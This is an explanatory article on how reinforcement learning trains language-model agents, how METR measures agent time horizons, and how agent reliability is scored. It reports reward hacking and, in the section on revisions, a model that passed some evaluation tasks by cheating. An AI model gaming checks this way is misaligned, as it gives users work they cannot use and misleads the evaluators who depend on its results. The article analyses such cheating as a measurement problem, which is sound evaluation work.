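# The limits of reinforcement learning and the reliability of AI agents on long tasks

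## How language-model agents are trained, and what a long task is

An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task ends. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the actions from higher-scoring attempts more likely. These agents finish some very long tasks but fail some short ones. Researchers describe RL both as the solution to this unreliability and as an obstacle to solving it.

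In late 2025 the AI developer Anthropic said that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat application, as Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. That was a developer's account of a best case, whereas OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives averages from the company's own research work. In October 2026 its agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that take four to eight. The kind of work mattered at least as much as the length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam gives an adjusted estimate that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes.

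Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained models by RL on logic puzzles of increasing depth and concluded that weakness in long reasoning is not fundamental to the architecture of language models and that better training could address it. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers, argues that the core bottleneck is in RL itself, because a single score at the end of an attempt gives little information about which action caused the outcome. These positions are compatible. The puzzles have exact answers and involve no outside world, so success on them is only indirect evidence about agents.

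### The agent loop

Suppose a user reports that a program crashes whenever a date field is empty, and a developer gives the report to an agent. The software around the model, called the harness, places the report and a list of available tools in the model's input. The model writes a command, perhaps a search for the function that reads dates. The harness runs the command in an isolated copy of the code repository and appends the output to the input. The model uses this longer input to write its next command, which might open a file, change three lines or run the tests. If a test fails, the harness appends the error message, and the model tries something else. The attempt ends when the model signals that the work is finished or the harness reaches a limit on turns, tokens or time.

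A turn is one model output and the environment's response, and a token is a word or part of a word. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. In one SWE-bench setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt, or roughly 2,000 tokens a turn.

The model's parameters usually stay fixed during an attempt, so the agent can keep track of its progress only through the text in its context and files it can reopen. That text is incomplete, because a repository contains much that no command has displayed yet. The harness controls what enters the text and which commands run, so a success rate measures the model and harness together.

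### Three stages of training

Training starts with next-word prediction. The model receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of text gives the model its grammar, its facts and much of its skill. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, measured the effect of extra training on mathematical text, using a small model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 2.9% to 20.5% after 150 billion tokens of this training.

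The second stage is imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning. The model is adjusted in the same way as before, but on text that records good examples. These can be questions with worked solutions for a mathematics model, or complete records of a person or another model fixing a bug for a coding agent, including the searches, edits and test runs. The model learns from these examples what an attempt looks like and how to phrase a command that the harness can run.

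The third stage is RL, in which the model generates its own attempts instead of copying a recording. The model can be treated as a policy, a rule that gives each possible next action a probability, and RL shifts those probabilities according to the scores the attempts receive. DeepSeek applied RL on about 144,000 questions to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through imitation. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition-level problems. The questions came from the imitation-stage data, so new questions cannot explain the gains, though the extra training itself might explain part of them.

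In the first wave of RL for language models, which Zhang dates to 2022–2023, the score came from a separate reward model that developers trained on human preferences and used to rate responses of about 500 tokens. DeepSeek's experiment also used a trained reward model. The next wave relied on verifiable rewards, which are scores computed by an automatic check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 if the checker finds the model's answer equivalent to the known answer and 0 otherwise. For the date bug, the check would be a test suite.

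Such checks can also be used outside mathematics and code. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 office tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, each with several pass-or-fail checks on the database after the agent finishes. A refund task might require the right order status, the right refund and no change to any other customer's record. The score is the product of the checks, so one failure makes it zero, and any sequence of actions that produces the right end state earns full marks. A check covers only what its designer thought to test, so an agent may be able to earn a high score without doing the intended work, which is called reward hacking.

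All of these are outcome rewards, which means that each attempt receives one score, at its end. Agents are still scored this way even though they now work through ten to more than a hundred turns. According to Zhang, the text covered by a single score has grown from about 500 tokens to between 100,000 and a million.

### One update with the group-relative method

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is a convenient algorithm for seeing what RL does with a score. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate what score to expect from each point in an attempt. That network takes up memory and computing power, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token carries a score. GRPO drops it and compares attempts with one another. One update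 runs as follows:

1. The current model makes a group of separate attempts at the same task.
2. The check or reward model scores each attempt.
3. The procedure computes an advantage for each attempt: (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The procedure adjusts the parameters so that tokens from attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and tokens from attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

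If two of eight attempts at the date bug pass the tests, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The successes are 0.75 above the mean and the failures 0.25 below it. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero because each measures an attempt's reward relative to the group's mean.

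Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. In a successful attempt, a pointless search gets the same +1.73 as the edit that fixed the crash. In a failed attempt, a correct diagnosis gets the same −0.58 as the botched edit that followed.

Clipping and a penalty keep an update from changing the model too much. Clipping takes the ratio of each token's probability under the new parameters to its probability under the old ones, and removes the incentive to push the ratio further once it leaves a narrow band around 1. The penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference copy, usually the model before RL.

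The same arithmetic gives different advantages for other results in a group of eight:

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

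The top row matters most for long tasks, where successes are rare and all eight attempts often fail. Every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group apart from the pull towards the reference copy. *RePO* (2025) notes that tasks that are too hard or too easy for the current model weaken the training signal in this way. Strictly, the formula would divide zero by zero in these cases. *OR Else* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a small constant in the denominator, which prevents the error but does not create a signal.

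Dividing by eight to get the standard deviation of 0.433 is a convention. Dividing by seven, as statisticians often do for a sample, gives 0.463 and advantages of +1.62 and −0.54. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts end the same way. Some researchers propose leaving this step out, but that gives less weight to the one success among many failures, which may be the most useful attempt in the batch.

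The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens within each attempt, so each token in a long failed attempt is penalised less than each token in a short one. A later variant, Dr. GRPO, corrects a bias that, according to *OR Else*, can favour longer responses.

### Steps, working time and context

"Long" has several meanings in this literature, and Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, complain that researchers routinely mix them up.

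The step horizon of a task is the number of dependent actions or reasoning steps it requires. It does not depend on which agent attempts the task. The steps need not involve tools. In the logic puzzles of Wang and colleagues, for example, the horizon is the depth of the proof that the model must find before it answers. This sense of length bears most directly on RL, because each added step is another action that training must evaluate from the final score.

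An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the working time a skilled human would need, regardless of how long the agent runs. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, popularised the measure. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. A time horizon also depends on whose working time is the reference. METR uses that of a generally skilled programmer, and Naam reports an estimate that a specialist in the particular area could be up to ten times faster.

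Context length is the number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. Chen and colleagues stress that it can vary independently of the number of steps. A harness can fit a task of many steps into a short context by summarising earlier work, though the summary may lose a detail that matters later. A large context is also different from long-term memory, because a system may still start every session with no memory of earlier ones.

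Ordinary work can be long by one of these measures and short by another. The office tasks that Li and colleagues built need only about four to nine actions on average, yet the agent must read company policies of up to 3,700 words. Watching a training run may take a person hours but require few decisions. That might be part of why OpenAI's agents do well at it, although the company's figures do not test this explanation.

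### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A single success rate does not separate an agent's capability (whether it can do a task at all) from its reliability (whether it can be trusted to do it), so two other measures are used. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work such as programming, where somebody can run the tests and keep the attempt that passes. The benchmark paper *τ-bench* (2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work such as customer service.

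If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the probability that all k succeed (pass^k) is p^k. At a success rate of 70%, pass@8 is 1 − 0.3^8, or about 99.99%, and pass^8 is 0.7^8, or about 5.8%.

Evaluators do not know p, so they estimate both measures from n attempts, of which c succeed. They estimate pass^k as the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain only successes, and pass@k as one minus the share that contain only failures. With n = 10, c = 7 and k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs, of which 21 contain two successes and 3 contain two failures, so the estimates are 47% for pass^2 and 93% for pass@2. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also requires that earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones. For example, if the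 first attempt issued the refund, the second is no longer an attempt at the same task.

Averages over many tasks need more care, because an agent's failures may be spread across all the tasks or concentrated in some. On the tasks of Li and colleagues, with 20 attempts at each, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts. It succeeded every time on 47.5% of the tasks (its pass^20) and averaged about 36% on the rest. If every task had had the same 66.5% chance of success, pass^20 would have been about 0.03%. The smaller model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so on most tasks it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

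GRPO also depends on the agent succeeding at a task sometimes but not always. A group of eight attempts yields a training signal only if it contains both a success and a failure, which happens about 94% of the time at a 70% success rate. Each update from such a group makes the successful behaviour more likely. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current policy and neither predicts nor bounds performance after training.

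## How long a task current agents can complete

On 20 November 2026 METR updated its measurements of the longest tasks that AI agents can complete. The update, by Kinniment and colleagues, adds a second suite of tasks, TH2. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also says that the length of task the best models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate equal to tenfold growth in a year.

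Both figures are second-hand, and "a working week" is hard to interpret without a success rate and a margin of error. METR's earlier publications include these details for most of the leading models up to early 2026 and explain how METR calculates such figures.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks whose success a program can check. TH1.1, the suite it introduced in January 2026, has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the shortest tasks in the original suite, 66 single-step software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The longer ones include research problems from the RE-Bench benchmark, on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

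METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time that somebody took while checking the task for faults.

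To test agents, METR first tries each model on a small development set to choose a suitable harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set, with a limit on tokens and time. Software and staff look for attempts that earned their score by cheating, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR finalizes the scores.

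The last step turns about a thousand passes and failures into one number. METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes, to the agent's results. With t for the human time that a task takes, the curve can be written as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p(t) is the probability that the agent succeeds, h is its 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and the probability is one half, whatever the value of β. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, so going from one minute to two counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from one hour to two. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate q:

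t(q) = h × ((1 − q) / q)^(1/β)

For the 80% horizon, (1 − q) / q is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter.

METR estimates the margin of error by bootstrapping. It randomly resamples its data, with repeats allowed, choosing first among families of related tasks, then among tasks, then among attempts. It refits the curve to each of many such samples and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

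An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt on about a third, failed in every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A time horizon therefore reflects both which tasks an agent can do and how reliably it does them.

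### The series since GPT-4

METR measured the first five rows of the table below with TH1.1 and published them in January 2026. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's page, as *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported them in April. For Claude Mythos Preview, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) gives roughly 16 hours. METR calls TH1.1 measurements above that length unreliable.

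| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
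| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | roughly 16 h | unreliable above 16 h |

GPT-6 Astra followed in September 2026, about seven months after Claude Opus 4.6. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months from 12 hours, they would have reached about 45 hours by then, which is close to the reported working week. This supports the trend, but only loosely, because the starting value could be anything from 5 to 66 hours and METR's two suites contain different tasks. Naam describes a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models, from a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Todd converted scores on Anthropic's internal capability index into task lengths, so his figure extrapolates the earlier relationship between the two without testing it on long tasks.

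METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using models that were at the frontier at release. The estimate depends on the starting year and the task suite. TH1 is the original suite of 170 tasks.

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
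| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the oldest models on TH1.1, so the 196-day figure in the right-hand column is based on old measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and new measurements of later models.

The reported doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. That is longer than the 89 days METR found in January for models since 2024, and shorter than the 131 days for models since 2023. Neither comparison shows that the pace changed, because the tasks and models differ. METR's first result, in March 2025, was a doubling time of about seven months, although Newsroom America says METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months.

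At the start of 2026, forecasts still commonly assumed that the 50% horizon doubled every seven months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra of METR explains that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She had made her forecasts in January, when Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours, and a month later they already felt much too conservative to her. By then, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, nearly halfway from five hours to 20.

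Whether the faster pace will last depends on the shape of the trend. METR compared several kinds of trend for models released up to March 2025 and found that steady exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

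*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post about the January revision, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing power. Spending on RL can multiply quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but later it can grow only as fast as the budget. The 3.6-month figure shows no such slowdown, but an average over many models would be slow to reflect one.

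### From 50% to 80% and beyond

A tool that fails half the time is not good enough for most practical purposes, so METR also reports 80% horizons. On TH1, it gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% cuts the task length by a factor of almost 11.

These two values fix the slope of the curve. Putting them into the formula in minutes gives 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), so β is about 0.585. Every doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of success (the number of successes per failure) by 2^−0.585, or two thirds. The same curve gives a task length for any other success rate:

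| Success rate | Task length for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min |
| 90% | about 7 min |
| 95% | about 2 min |
| 99% | about 7 s |

The figure in the last row is very uncertain because METR's data hardly constrain it. Taken literally, it would mean that one of the best models of 2025 could not be relied on for anything longer than a few keystrokes.

Small changes near the middle of the curve have large effects on the 99% horizon. If the 80% horizon had been 32 minutes instead of 27, the 99% horizon would have been 12 seconds. The choice of curve matters even more. One alternative assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, and it gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes from the same 50% horizon.

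The calculation also produces an implausible ranking. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's TH1 values for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds. At 99% reliability, GPT-5 would then handle tasks four times as long as Claude Opus 4.5 could, even though its 50% horizon is half as long. This difference could be real, but uncertainty about the slopes is a simpler explanation.

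Measuring the 99% horizon directly would be difficult too. Suppose METR used its 66 shortest tasks, with six attempts at each. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would fail about 4 of the 396 attempts. If one task had a faulty check that rejected every answer, all six attempts at it would fail, and the measured rate would drop to about 97.5%. The faulty check would then cause more of the failures than the agent's own errors. METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, they would have to be very short, and timing people on them would be hard. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so.

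That similarity holds over the whole series but not from one model to the next. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on TH1 roughly doubled, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 to 27 minutes. The newer model completed more of the long tasks but was not much more dependable on moderately long ones. The 50% horizon was between four and five times the 80% horizon for o3, between five and six times for GPT-5, and almost 11 times for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap seems to have narrowed again since. In Naam's version of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of 4 hours, about a quarter of its 50% horizon. These ratios show no steady trend, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview depends on a 50% horizon at the edge of what METR can measure.

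### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

To locate an agent's 50% horizon, a test needs both tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. METR has too few tasks that the newest agents usually fail. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less. TH1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the upper end of its interval was 66 hours.

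Lee points out that this makes it unclear whether progress sped up in early 2026 or only appeared to on the chart. METR's staff had urged the same caution. David Rein, one of its researchers, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR intends the longer tasks in TH2 to fix the problem.

Long tasks are also expensive to time. People completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the other 26. The part of the scale that matters most for recent models therefore depends largely on judgement.

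There are also doubts about the measured times. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR's description of its contractors partly answers this criticism by showing that they are experienced in the relevant fields, but it does not show that they are typical or that a handful of people per task is enough.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors could matter. METR treats each task's human time as an exact quantity. The reanalysis treats it as uncertain and carries that uncertainty through to the horizons, with these results:

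- The confidence intervals on the horizons widen by 14%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, that would mean anything from 2 hours 19 minutes to 12 hours 16 minutes.
- Counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successful times, which leaves out people who would have needed longer.
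- The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and correcting the error lowers the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler points out that this could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data cannot confirm or rule out. The recorded times would then understate how long the hard tasks take a typical professional. Suppose a typical professional would need twice the recorded time on tasks at Claude Opus 4.5's level, while the times at GPT-4's level were right. The horizon would then have doubled about seven and a half times between the two models instead of six and a half, so the true doubling time would be shorter.

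METR thinks its times are probably too long because its contractors come to each task without context, whereas someone who does such work every day already knows the code and the tools. Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

The time a task takes people may not always reflect how difficult it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. He used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker from the same set of answers. He also replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where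 tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI systems.

Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons may have risen rapidly between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 partly because agents were crossing this flat stretch, where difficulty barely changes with task length. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, at 25 and 27 minutes, also fall inside it. A small change in an agent's success rate there can move its 80% horizon a long way, so the small gain between those two models may be partly an artefact. Fithian's flexible curve predicts held-out results better than the straight line does, and he recommends publishing diagnostic plots of this kind alongside any time horizon.

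### Revisions and the scoring of cheating

METR has revised its estimates for the same models several times. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Nearly all the new estimates lay inside the old confidence intervals, so the revision suggests that the estimates are very uncertain more than that the first version was mistaken.

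At the same time, METR replaced its own evaluation software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the original tasks, the switch lowered o3's horizon from 94 minutes to 78 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. Two of the five models METR compared, GPT-4o and o3, had significantly higher success rates under Vivaria. METR attributes this to the way Vivaria prompted the models and managed their tools, and considers the switch a small part of the overall revision.

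In March 2026 METR corrected an error in regularisation, the part of its curve-fitting procedure that keeps parameters from taking extreme values. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a METR note from that month, reports that the correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The January values for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are therefore probably somewhat too high.

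How evaluators score cheating can matter far more than any of these changes. In June 2026 METR reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated in some of its attempts. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts.

Suppose an agent attempts a 20-hour task six times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails once and passes by cheating three times. Its success rate is 33% (2 of 6) if cheating counts as failure, 67% (2 of 3) if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 83% (5 of 6) if cheating counts as success. A few changes of this size among the longest tasks determine whether the fitted curve crosses 50% within the range of task lengths in the suite or far beyond it.

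Each of the three rules for scoring an attempt in which the agent cheated has a drawback. Counting the attempt as a failure can understate the agent's capability, because the agent might have been able to do the work honestly. Discarding the attempt assumes that the agent would have done as well on it as on the rest, which is doubtful if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck. Counting it as a success gives credit for work that nobody could use. If the question is whether a user can depend on an agent, counting the attempt as a failure is the most relevant rule, because the user did not get what they asked for.

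The highest of the three values is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to more than 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. METR said its June figures were not robust, and two of the three values are well above 16 hours, the point beyond which TH1.1 is no longer reliable.

### What a time horizon does not measure

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, though many readers take it to be how long an agent can work alone. The two differ because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Anthropic said Claude could run unattended for 30 hours, but that figure cannot be placed on METR's chart without knowing how long the same work would take a person.

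A large amount of work is not necessarily a long task. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical multi-hour task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such a task also has a long step horizon, although METR does not count the steps.

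The horizons also apply only to the kinds of work that METR tests. In other fields, METR has found similar exponential growth from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is, though enthusiasts have used it to claim that human-level AI is close and worried readers have used it as evidence of coming catastrophe.

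Even within software, the tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences. A program must be able to score the result, which limits how open-ended a task can be. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to conserve a scarce resource, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

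METR accepts most of Witkin's premises. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate jobs, and it compares the horizon to what a new employee or an outside contractor could do in that time. Its own research found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. METR and Witkin disagree about what the measurements still show. The measurements still compare models over several years on one scale, and the growth they record holds up after the reanalysis of human times, although the individual horizons do not.

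The November update addresses part of the criticism by including tasks that require judgement, on which models did worse than people. Results from real work also suggest caution. If GPT-6 Astra's working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its success rate falls with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.5's, it would succeed on about 82% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI estimates a success rate of 46% on its own research tasks of two to four hours.

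## How consistently agents succeed, in tests and in real work

An agent that always fails at the same tasks is easier to work with than one that fails just as often but unpredictably, because users can learn which tasks to give it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference. The team, at Princeton University, borrowed its idea of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where an average success rate tells a regulator very little. The US aviation authority, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Four concerns recur across these industries, and the study turns them into twelve measures for AI agents:

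| Dimension | What the study measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost similar amounts |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats and tool interfaces change, and when someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and how well it does both together |
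| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

### How the measures work

Outcome consistency starts from the share p of attempts at a task that succeed. A pass-or-fail result has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is the same as:

(2p − 1)²

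The agent's score is the average of this value over all tasks. With five attempts at each task, only three values are possible:

| Successes out of 5 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

The researchers wanted to measure reliability separately from accuracy, so an agent gets the highest score on a task it fails every time. For example, two agents might each succeed in 60% of their attempts at ten tasks. The one that always passes six tasks and always fails the other four scores 1, while the one that passes each task three times out of five scores 0.04.

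If a fair coin toss decided each attempt, an agent would occasionally pass or fail all five by luck, and its average score would be 0.2. A score of 0.3 is therefore only 0.1 above chance.

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% when its tools start failing scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 40% to 36%.

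To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after a task how confident it was that it had succeeded. An agent that always answers "70%" and succeeds 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help a user choose which results to check. They also measured discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher confidence. The Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where success is 1 and failure is 0. The agent that always answers "70%" would score 1 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²), or 0.79.

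Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, with only the Brier score used for predictability. The researchers report safety separately. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, so an agent that caused a catastrophe in 1% of its tasks and no harm in the rest would still score 0.99. Averaging that score with the others would hide the risk further.

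### Fifteen models over two years

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model was tested on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in customer service, changing bookings and issuing refunds. The researchers used 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

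Every model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness in how the model picks its next token. Attempts still differed because of effects such as rounding errors and changes in server load. The researchers then reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats the tools used.

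Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the structure of τ-bench's customer-service tasks makes consistent behaviour easier, but that the difficulty of the benchmarks or the test procedure may also contribute to the difference.

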